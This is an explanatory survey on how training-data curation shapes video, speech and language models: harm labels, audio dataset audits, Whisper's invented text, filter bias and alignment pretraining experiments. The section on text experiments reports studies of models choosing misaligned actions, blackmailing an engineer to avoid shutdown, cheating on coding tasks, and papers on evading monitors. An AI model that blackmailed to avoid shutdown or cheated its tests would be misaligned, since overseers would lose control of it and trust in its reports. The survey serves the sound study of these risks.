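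The labels didn't make the models safe. The researchers had another language model search for prompts that would elicit bad output, and the scores kept getting worse over ten rounds with no clear plateau. The same classifier assigned the labels and graded the results, so any insult it failed to recognise would have been missed in both the labels and the scores.

Video developers already use a similar method for quality. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) describes adding a motion score to the end of each caption, both in training and when the model generates video. A harm label could work the same way. Motif's captioner already tags unsafe content, but its developers use the tag to decide what to delete. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a video model with harm labels, and Korbak and colleagues' results may not carry over from text to video.

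The labels would be unreliable because harmful clips are rare. In the earlier example of 100 million clips, more than 95% of the clips that the detector flagged were harmless. Labelling these clips instead of removing them would keep them in the training data, but they would make up most of what the model learned to call harmful. If many were news reports or dances, steering the generator away from the label would steer it away from those too. Any harmful clips that the detector missed would be labelled acceptable.

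More specific labels could reduce this problem. The label "assault, shown in a news report" gives a model more information than "harmful", and developers could get that context by checking whole videos before cutting them. Video-language models would benefit most, because they need to recognise an assault. But a generator that has learned the label can also produce an assault scene on request, and anyone who can run an open generator can prompt it with any label. Developers would still have to remove child sexual abuse material rather than label it.

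## What speech and sound add

Many captioners work only from frames, so the model has to get what people say in a clip, and how they say it, from another source. Developers can transcribe the sound, train a model directly on the audio, or keep the soundtrack paired with the picture. Almost all the evidence on these methods comes from speech and audio models, not video generators.

### How sound enters training

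Transcription is the cheapest way to use speech. A speech recogniser turns the speech into text, which the developer adds to a language model's corpus or gives to a captioner. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) cite press reports that OpenAI used its recogniser, Whisper, to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4. Transcripts also take up much less space than audio. In *Sound Check*, Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2025) compare AudioSet, a collection of two million ten-second YouTube clips, with a text collection about 30% of its size. AudioSet contains about 52 million spoken words, while the text collection contains 153 billion words.

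A model can also learn from the sound itself. A common method, wav2vec 2.0, turns a recording into a sequence of short sound units, hides some of them, and trains the model to pick the right unit for each gap from among wrong ones. In *From 2.1M Hours of Raw Broadcast Audio to Finnish Speech SSL*, Getman, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) pretrained models this way on 471,000 hours of speech, mostly from radio and television. The model doesn't need a transcript, so accent, pitch and pauses remain in the data. Other audio models predict the next sound token, much as a language model predicts the next word.

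Audio-video generators, and video-language models that take in sound, learn from the soundtrack and the picture together. This works best when the two match, but often they don't. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) removed AudioSet's vaguest categories and found that only 658 of 3,518 clips had one clear sound coming from a visible object. In the others, an alarm might ring out of shot or several sounds might overlap. If someone screams off camera, the model learns to associate the scream with whatever is in the frame.

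### What a transcript leaves out

The transcript of "take your time" is the same whether a nurse says it to reassure a patient or a man blocking a doorway says it as a threat. Transcripts usually omit the tone that makes "great job" an insult and the pause before a reluctant "yes", which may be the only sign that the speaker didn't agree. They also leave out accents, so a language model can't learn from them how listeners treat people who speak differently.

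Many tests wouldn't reveal this loss. Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues point out in *SONIC-O1* (2026) that benchmarks for video models often treat audio as optional or replace it with transcripts and subtitles.

A filter that reads transcripts can't detect harm that is only in the voice. For *Beyond Content* (2026), Ba, Yi and colleagues collected 32,561 English clips and labelled whether any harm came from the words, the voice or both. Of the 16,232 clips they labelled toxic, 6,728 (41%) were toxic only because of the voice. The researchers deliberately made such clips by having a language model write harmless sentences and a speech generator perform them in threatening or suggestive voices, so the 41% doesn't show how common such speech is outside the dataset. Their definition of "toxic" also includes sarcasm and horror, so a filter trained on these labels might remove ghost stories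 that are told well.

Toxicity detectors that use sound do better than those that use only text. *ToxicTone* (2025) reports that adding acoustic and emotional cues clearly improved detection in Mandarin. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), classifiers with access to the speech were also less likely to wrongly flag people for mentioning a social group.

*MuTox* (2024) presents one such detector, which was trained with labelled speech in 30 languages and is meant to work in more than 100 without transcribing the speech. But some dataset makers still search for harmful words instead. *AudSemThinker* (2025) describes checking a dataset scraped from YouTube for terms related to child abuse, hate speech, sexual content and harassment. The check found none, but it couldn't have detected a threatening tone.

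### What audits of audio datasets found

Agnew and colleagues carried out the broadest audit. They reviewed papers on audio models posted between May 2023 and May 2024 and found 175 datasets: 80 of speech, 61 of music, 31 of other sounds and 3 that combined speech and music. They judged that about a fifth of the speech datasets and a third of the datasets of music or other sounds probably infringed copyright. Of the 77 speech datasets whose languages they checked, 50 were entirely in English.

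They then examined nine large or popular datasets more closely. They searched transcripts for words that name social groups, ran a toxicity classifier on the text, and listened to samples. In every dataset but one, "man" appeared two to ten times as often as "woman". To find which words went with each gender, they used pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,k) = \log \frac{p(w,k)}{p(w)\,p(k)}$$

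This measure is positive when a word $w$ and a keyword $k$ occur together more often than they would by chance. Words for women were more strongly associated with family, childcare and "beauty", and words for men with "power" and "dead".

The classifier flagged only 1% to 3% of each dataset as toxic, but this amounts to hundreds of hours. Thousands of racist and homophobic terms appeared in three of the datasets, including LibriVox, in which volunteers read books that are often over a century old. More than half of the speech papers used LibriVox or datasets derived from it, so the attitudes in old novels may reach many speech models. Because the classifier worked on text, it would have missed any harm conveyed only by the voice.

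Listening to the audio revealed problems that word counts could not show. Some non-Western music in AudioSet had the label "funny music," and a model that learns the label may also learn the condescension. Many AudioSet clips were over ten years old and had fewer than 1,000 views, and some showed children talking to the camera. The uploaders could reasonably have expected few people to see the clips.

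Consent is especially difficult for speech because a voice can identify a person even without a name. The nine datasets contain the voices of tens of thousands of people, sometimes with their names and, in material from YouTube, their faces. None of the datasets records speakers' race, disability or sexual orientation, which protects privacy but makes it hard to check which groups are missing. A later audit, *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026), examines whether speakers could describe their gender in their own words, how researchers recruited them, and whether the work had an ethics review. Outsiders can't check these things for most proprietary datasets. Developers had released only 16 of the 77 in Agnew and colleagues' sample.

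### Phrases nobody said

Speech recognisers sometimes write sentences that nobody said, and some of these show what the recogniser was trained on. In spring 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed each recording twice, looked for extra words that changed between runs, and checked those by hand. About 1.4% of the transcriptions contained invented text. The transcription of one speaker retelling Cinderella ended with "Thank you for watching!", a common sign-off in online videos.

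The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful. Of all the inventions, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% made up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated video hosts, thanked viewers or gave web links. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers, and long pauses made inventions more likely. OpenAI then updated Whisper, and by December 2023 only 12 of the 187 recordings that had led to invented text still did.

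The clearest link to training data comes from recordings without speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper 301,317 such recordings, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". More than 500 credited the volunteer subtitlers of Amara.org. Hardly anyone says a subtitle credit aloud, so Whisper almost certainly learned it from subtitle files. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that Whisper's decoder is a language model, which produces familiar text when the audio provides little information.

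Koenecke and colleagues tested five other companies' systems, but only on recordings where Whisper had failed. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues tested seven recognisers, including three from NVIDIA, on 3,611 difficult clips from company earnings calls. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips, and 13 words and phrases, including "thank you" and "okay", appeared in every system's inventions. The rates would be much lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed.

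Newer speech recognisers still invent text, though less of it. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reports that an OpenAI recogniser released that December invented about 90% less than Whisper v2 in an internal test with noise and silence. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advises developers to check that the new models don't insert suggested keywords that nobody spoke. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that two other recent recognisers, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for about 25% of noise-only files, while a method designed to recognise uncertain sound did so for 4.5%.

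One version of Whisper is still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, and developers use Whisper's transcripts to train other speech recognisers. They usually filter out the invented sentences first. Zolkepli argues that this removes the evidence of the fault without correcting it, because the new model is never trained on silent recordings paired with blank transcripts.

Adding silence and noise to the training data makes a speech model less likely to invent words, but it can also make the model miss real speech. A Malay version of Whisper trained this way wrote words for 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for a standard version. However, when speakers actually said phrases that Whisper often invents, it recognised only 41% of them, compared with 70% for the standard version. Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on both non-speech recordings and synthetic speech containing those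 phrases. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recognised 83% of the spoken phrases. Like the harm labels that Korbak and colleagues tested on text, this method teaches the model a distinction that it would not learn from deletion alone.

These errors can spread to a video corpus. If a recogniser transcribes background music as "thanks for watching", a captioner that uses the transcript may describe a host addressing an audience. If the recogniser outputs a violent sentence that nobody said, a text filter may remove a harmless clip, and this would happen more often to clips of people who pause a lot.

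### Voices that confidence filters remove

Developers can also use a recogniser's confidence to decide which recordings to keep. Getman and colleagues started with 2.1 million hours of Finnish broadcasts. Detecting speech reduced this to 1.2 million hours, and removing segments with identical transcripts left 890,000. They then gave each segment a confidence score:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log P(\hat{y}_t \mid X)$$

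Here $X$ is the recording, $\hat{y}_t$ is the recogniser's best guess at moment $t$, and $S$ is the set of moments when it guesses a character rather than a blank. Segments had to score at least −0.1 to be kept, which means the recogniser gave its guesses an average probability of at least about 90%. The average is geometric, so a few very uncertain characters lower it sharply. This left 471,000 hours.

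Models trained on speech selected by the filter made 3% to 7% fewer errors than models trained on speech selected by language, even though they had less data. The final set was about 99% Finnish, although the archive contained roughly 80,000 hours of English. That suits a Finnish recogniser, but a developer who used the same filter for a general video corpus would lose most speech in other languages without deciding to exclude it.

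Accents are at risk for the same reason. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites studies that consistently find more errors for non-native speakers and regional accents, and *Connecting the Dots* (2026) reports that gaps persist between standard and minority varieties of English. If confidence falls along with accuracy, a strict cutoff can turn a small difference into a large loss. Suppose clips in a standard accent all score −0.08 and clips in a regional accent all score −0.12. The average probabilities are 92% and 89%, but a cutoff of −0.1 keeps all the standard-accent clips and removes all the regional ones. Shouting, crying and whispering could also lower the score, so the cutoff could remove some of the most emotional scenes.

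Getman and colleagues don't report which accents their filter removed. Their models did about as well on colloquial Finnish as earlier ones trained on cleaner talk radio, so the filter doesn't seem to have harmed performance on everyday speech overall. But they acknowledge that removing identical transcripts loses some voices, because when many people say the same short sentence, the filter keeps only one of them.

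### When sound, picture and text disagree

Chen, Chakka and colleagues tested which source a model relies on when picture and sound conflict. They made a second version of each of their 658 matched clips with the wrong soundtrack, such as a church bell with the sound of a barking dog. They then asked four models to name what the video showed and, separately, what it sounded like.

When the clips had the wrong soundtrack, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT identified what was in the picture about as well as before, but their accuracy on the sound fell to between 1% and 4%. The other two models lost accuracy on both questions. When the researchers silenced the clips and asked about the sound, Gemini still chose the right label 59% of the time by guessing from the picture. False captions misled all four models, and two did worse with a false caption than with the wrong soundtrack. Overall, text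 had the most influence, followed by the picture and then the sound.

These models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may balance the sources better. The test also measures which input a trained model uses to name objects and sounds, not which part of a clip it learns human behavior from. Further training can change this order. Chen, Chakka and colleagues tuned a model on both matched and mismatched clips, and it became better at answering from the source the question asked about. Curators could therefore keep some mismatched clips and label the sound and picture separately.

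Errors in captions and transcripts may be the most harmful kind for video-language models, because a model that relies on text may miss a frightened face or a threatening voice. Correcting the text is therefore a sensible priority, but deleting offensive words wouldn't fix a caption that describes a menacing man in a doorway as patient.

A generator that produces sound also learns to reproduce the soundtrack, so cleaning the captions would leave the man's threatening voice in its training data. Muting the clip removes the voice, but the video still shows the listener's fear without its cause.

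A developer could instead check the text, sound and picture separately and remove a clip if any of them fails. This would catch more harmful clips but also remove more harmless ones. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless clips could together remove almost 6% of them. Comparing the three results before deleting anything would save some of these clips, such as a news report in which the picture shows violence but the reporter's voice and words make the context clear.

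## What experiments on text show about data and dispositions

The strongest evidence on how curation shapes dispositions comes from language models, because researchers have trained copies on different text and compared how they behave.

### Text about AI and the conduct of models

The web contains a great deal of writing about AI, including films and novels in which machines turn on people and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. A language model that has to answer as an AI assistant may take its idea of how an assistant behaves from such text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 550 billion tokens: 500 billion of general web text, then 50 billion of better text in a stage called midtraining. The models differed in what they read about AI:

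- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read the same text without most documents about AI. A keyword list removed any document that named an AI company or a character such as HAL 9000, or that paired a word like "robot" with one like "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents.
- Another model read the unfiltered text plus documents about misaligned AIs, which act against what their developers and users intend. These made up about 1% of the total.
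- The last read the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents about aligned AIs, which act as intended.

Language models wrote the nearly 15 million added documents, in forms such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries. Each described an AI in a difficult situation, what it chose and why it rejected the alternative.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents about them so they could test whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the post-trained scores, the researchers also instructed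 the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| With misaligned examples | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| With aligned examples | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

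Filtering reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and adding aligned examples reduced them to 9%. The pattern was the same on held-out questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Of the four models, it was also the most likely to choose answers based on their position. Its score may partly reflect uncertainty about what an AI assistant would do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good examples create a disposition than that ordinary web text creates a bad one.

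All four models went through the same post-training, on two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The model pretrained with aligned examples still chose the misaligned action less often, 9% of the time against 34% for the unfiltered model. But a model can also reach a low rate without pretraining on such documents. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size that hadn't been trained on them, chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time with the same instruction.

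With the aligned examples, average accuracy on seven tests of ability also fell from 49% to 45%, including drops of 11 points each on an easy science test and a test of physical common sense. Adding the examples only at the end of training reduced the drop in the average to two points. Some of these differences may be chance, because the researchers trained each mix only once, as each run cost about $35,000.

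Examples added late in training worked surprisingly well. In one variant, after its normal training, the unfiltered model was trained on another billion tokens, half of them about aligned AIs. This used about a tenth as many examples as the full run, yet after post-training the two models scored almost the same.

### Whether bad examples can help

The model whose training data included text about misaligned AIs throughout was the most misaligned of the four before post-training, but afterwards it chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

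Their other runs complicate this. When they added the misaligned examples only during midtraining or after it, the models chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time before post-training, and 42% and 43% afterwards, which is worse than the unfiltered model. These models were trained on about a tenth as many examples, so either the timing or the quantity could explain the difference. The odd model had begun to improve during midtraining, while it was still being trained on text about misaligned AIs, and the researchers have no explanation for that. A single run is not enough evidence to justify adding such material on purpose.

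A separate experiment, reported in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), suggests a possible mechanism. The researchers trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the training data, and they trained two models at each level. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic.

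One of these, called steering, relies on the fact that a network often represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. Software finds the direction that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. This works badly if other concepts lie along nearly the same direction, because the push disturbs them too. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement, and for a concept $i$ they define it as

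$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept shares its direction with nothing else and 1 if another concept lies along the same line. In a tiny model with more concepts than dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. Filtering nearly all toxic text out of a corpus could therefore leave a model with a blurred idea of toxicity, which later correction can't target precisely.

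The larger models behaved as this predicts. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Tuning on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

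Weak steering barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text, but strong steering made its predictions noticeably worse. Adding 4chan text to the training data helped steering most when it made up around 10% of the data, and larger shares made the steered models more toxic again.

Training on toxic text helps only if the developer goes on to correct the model. Without steering, the 4chan model was the more toxic of the two, so anyone who switched off the steering in an open model would get a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the data. Toxicity is also partly a matter of vocabulary and tone, which a small model can easily learn to recognise. It is unknown whether cruelty or deceit works the same way. Developers can also label bad text instead of deleting it, and Korbak and colleagues reduced toxicity by doing this during pretraining.

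### How well the effects last

Tice and colleagues tested small models with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the Tice team's documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

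On the original questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. On more realistic tests, the order mostly disappeared. In conversations, both copies trained on text about AI behaved at least as well as the third, and on one benchmark the copy trained on text about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on good examples. In agent tasks, which included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the averages didn't differ significantly. Perhaps training on any text about AI behavior makes a model more sensitive to the subject, whether the AIs in the text behave well or badly.

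Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on texts about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. In a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Such improvements also survived further training by trial and error. Tice and colleagues had found that fiction did little, but many of the stories in *Teaching Claude Why* described what the AI was thinking and why it acted as it did.

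Explanations made a large difference in post-training too. Kutasov and colleagues tuned a model on thousands of conversations in which an assistant passes up a chance to misbehave, in scenarios much like those in the test. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning in its replies, misconduct fell to about 3%.

Later training can also undo what the documents taught. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fair rules or by lowest cost. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which both approaches give the same answer. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of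 the tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew, the figure dropped to 13%.

The second model could still recite the charter and endorsed the rules about as often as the first, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

The documents still mattered when the tuning left a question open. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. But the documents offered little protection against bad tuning. When Tice and colleagues tuned their models on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, all four, including the one given aligned examples, began to give harmful answers on other subjects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure with about 56,000 documents meant to stop a model that learns to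 cheat on its tasks from misbehaving more widely.

Pretraining text seems to set a model's default behavior, which matters most in situations that later training doesn't cover. If the same holds for video generators, a developer could curate footage carefully and still lose the benefit by later tuning the model on badly chosen preferences.

### Removing knowledge

Filtering has a clearer record when the aim is to keep knowledge out of a model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document in a pretraining corpus, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold. They trained one model on the filtered text and another on the same number of unfiltered documents.

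On multiple-choice questions about such weapons, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction, because a model that guesses would get 25% right and only the part above that reflects knowledge:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The filter removed a third of the model's knowledge of weapons without significantly lowering its scores on general knowledge, code and prose. But the unfiltered model had little such knowledge to begin with, so the result can't show how much a filter would remove from a far more capable model.

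The researchers compared several classifiers on synthetic documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model, tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. The filter worked when they used the small model alone, but when they added Sonnet as a second check, the trained model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than it would have had with no filter. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. A good score on a test set may therefore be a poor guide to how a filter affects the trained model.

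Removing text from the training data may keep a model from learning how to make a nerve agent, but it doesn't teach a model how to behave. A model that has never read about an AI facing shutdown will still act somehow when it faces shutdown, based on whatever it learned elsewhere. This may be why Tice and colleagues reduced misalignment much more by adding examples of aligned AI behavior than by removing text about AI. Doing both lowered the misalignment rate to 4% before post-training, but after post-training the combination was only two percentage points better than adding examples alone. The added documents often showed an AI considering a bad option before rejecting it, and a thorough filter would have removed them.

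Some material may affect both a model's abilities and its dispositions. For example, a paper on how an AI could evade its monitors contains knowledge that a badly disposed model could use. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out such papers, which might make a model both less able and less inclined to misbehave.

Deleting text from the training data also has an advantage over training a model to refuse. Refusal leaves the knowledge in place, and anyone with a copy of the model can try to bring it out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering makes open models safer, even when people fine-tune them on harmful text. In July 2026 Anthropic described an alternative that confines sensitive knowledge to parts of a language model that the developer can switch on or off.

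### Who gets filtered out

Filters that target harmful text also reduce some groups' presence in the data more than others'. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found eight kinds of filtering strategy, from keyword lists to human review. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned none. Recent reports tended to disclose less than those from a few years earlier.

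The reports don't say which people's mentions the filters removed, so Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters themselves on English web pages. They matched names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people and sorted the matches by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here means people from formerly colonised countries or from minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

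| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

All five filters for harmful language removed one of the two groups of women at the highest rate. The list of obscene words includes "sex" and "nude", and the occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. A developer may want some of these removals, but the filters also removed mentions of actresses and singers. The tools also disagreed about what was harmful. The profanity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another toxicity classifier flagged.

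The word list had little effect on the collection as a whole, reducing women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filter based on Reddit instead raised that share to 24.7%. But it could not replace a safety filter, because it kept 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

The method counts only people prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia, and Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't train models on the results. A drop of 0.3 points in women's share may not change a model noticeably. The greater concern is that, on a narrow subject such as sexual health or abuse, a word list could remove much of what women have written about their own lives.

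### Which of these methods would work for video

These experiments depended on ways to sort text that take little compute. Tice and colleagues needed only a keyword list, and Anthropic's classifier was small enough to run on an entire pretraining corpus. Keywords don't work on footage itself. A large company could afford to run a video classifier such as SafeLens on a whole corpus, but SafeLens detects categories such as violence and bullying, not whether bystanders help. Developers could therefore sort footage by obvious harm, though with many errors, but they would need new detectors to sort it by everyday conduct.

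Text researchers can also have documents written to order. If a developer wanted aligned examples to make up 1% of a corpus like the 200 million clips that NVIDIA kept, it would need two million clips, or at least 2,800 hours of footage. A video generator could produce these, but a model trained on them would pick up the generator's tendencies, and the open generators did poorly on SVBench's tests of social behaviour. Real footage avoids this problem, and a developer can easily show chosen clips more often, as Meta did with Kinetics, but it is difficult to find enough clips of people behaving well.

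Footage also tends to leave out people's reasons, which made a big difference in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. A film of someone returning a lost wallet shows the act but rarely the thought behind it. A developer could have a captioner add the reason, but captioners can misjudge motives, so it would be safer to use reasons that someone states in the clip.

Repeated training runs are harder to do for video than for text. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 chips. The VidaForge team managed repeated runs only with small generators at the start of training, and their output could not have been used to judge how the people in it treat each other. A generator good enough for that needs far more computation, and scoring it requires judging whole videos, whereas Tice and colleagues only had to count answers to two-choice questions.

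The success of examples added late in training suggests an experiment that takes less compute than training several video generators from scratch. A developer could continue training copies of one finished generator, each on different footage, and compare how people behave in the videos the copies make. This would test the effect of adding footage but not of filtering it, because every copy would already have learned from the clips a filter would have removed.

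## What removing content does to image and video generators

The proper way to test a filter is to train one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. Most of the direct evidence comes from studies that did this with still-image generators. Some of these studies tested concept filtering, which removes every example of a chosen concept from the training data to prevent the model from producing it. This may not work, because a generator can produce images of things that were not in its training data.

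### Combining what a model has seen separately

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes an early OpenAI image generator that could put a corgi, a bow tie and a birthday hat into one picture. This ability to combine concepts learned from separate examples is called composition. But the model failed when asked for a mouse hunting a lion or a car with triangular wheels.

Composition means that deleting every example of a forbidden combination need not remove the ability to produce it. Suppose a developer deletes all pictures of children holding guns but keeps other pictures of children and other pictures of guns. The model still learns what each looks like and may put them together on request. As a rough approximation, its chance of success is

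$$P(\text{combination}) \approx p_a \, p_b \, j$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the chances that it draws each ingredient correctly and $j$ is the chance that it joins them properly. If it draws each ingredient correctly 90% of the time and joins them half the time, it succeeds in about 40% of attempts. Deleting the combined pictures can only lower $j$. Deleting one ingredient so thoroughly that the model draws it 1% of the time cuts the total to under half a percent.

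Curators may not have to remove every example of a concept to keep a model from learning it. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on simple synthetic images and varied the number of examples of one class from 0 to 300. The models did worse on concepts that were rare in training, and the researchers suggest that keeping a concept below some critical frequency could be enough. Nobody knows where that threshold lies for photographs of people.

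To prevent a harmful combination of two kinds of content, the developer therefore has to either remove one, which leaves a model that can't draw it in any setting, or keep both and rely on other safeguards. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reports that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, described this choice to users. He said it was too dangerous to let the company's generator make both pictures of children and pornography, so one had to go, and the company removed the pornography.

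Another option is to edit the model after training. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) describes tuning a generator so that a request for kids with guns produced only kids, while requests for kids or for guns still worked. This avoids narrowing what the model can generate, but someone has to think of each forbidden combination in advance, and the model still retains both concepts.

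### The first filtered generators

Nichol and colleagues also tried to remove every image of a person from a collection of several hundred million images. They trained a classifier on several thousand hand-labelled images and set it to miss fewer than 1% of those showing people. It missed none when tested on 1,024 further images. They trained a small version of GLIDE on the remaining images, and their testers never got it to produce a recognisable human.

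The filtered model still reproduced social stereotypes. It drew more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and its pictures of "a religious place" tended to look like churches. Filtering out people didn't remove these associations because images of objects and buildings carry them too. The filtered model was also worse at drawing the recycling symbol than a model of the same size trained on all the data, although nobody had filtered that symbol out. The researchers suspect this was because it had fewer images to learn from.

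OpenAI removed graphic violence and sexual content from the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, but kept images of people. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images, reasoning that a model can learn something new later but can't easily forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images were allowed under OpenAI's rules. To check the effect of filtering, the company trained one GLIDE model on the full data and another on the filtered data.

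The filtered model produced less explicit material when asked for it. But when asked for "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered model had drawn men more often than women. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI gives two likely reasons for this. The original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers may themselves have been biased.

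That drop is too small to explain the results for CEOs. If "man" and "woman" had been equally common at first, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. Either the generator exaggerated a small shift, or the filters removed a larger share of women from some types of picture than from others. Word counts for the whole collection can't show which happened.

OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of image that the filters had thinned out. In its example, half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Two cats then remain for every dog, and counting each dog twice in training restores the balance. To do this without naming the categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and used the weight

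$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier assigns an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. OpenAI deliberately chose a weak classifier so that it would pick up broad categories that the filter had reduced, since a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule.

With the weights applied, "man" and "woman" both came within 1% of their original frequency. After further training with the weights, the filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where the bias had appeared. But upweighting can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

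According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst categories, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. An early version of DALL·E 3 then drew people who were mostly white, young and female. Too much else had changed between the two systems to attribute this reversal to the filters.

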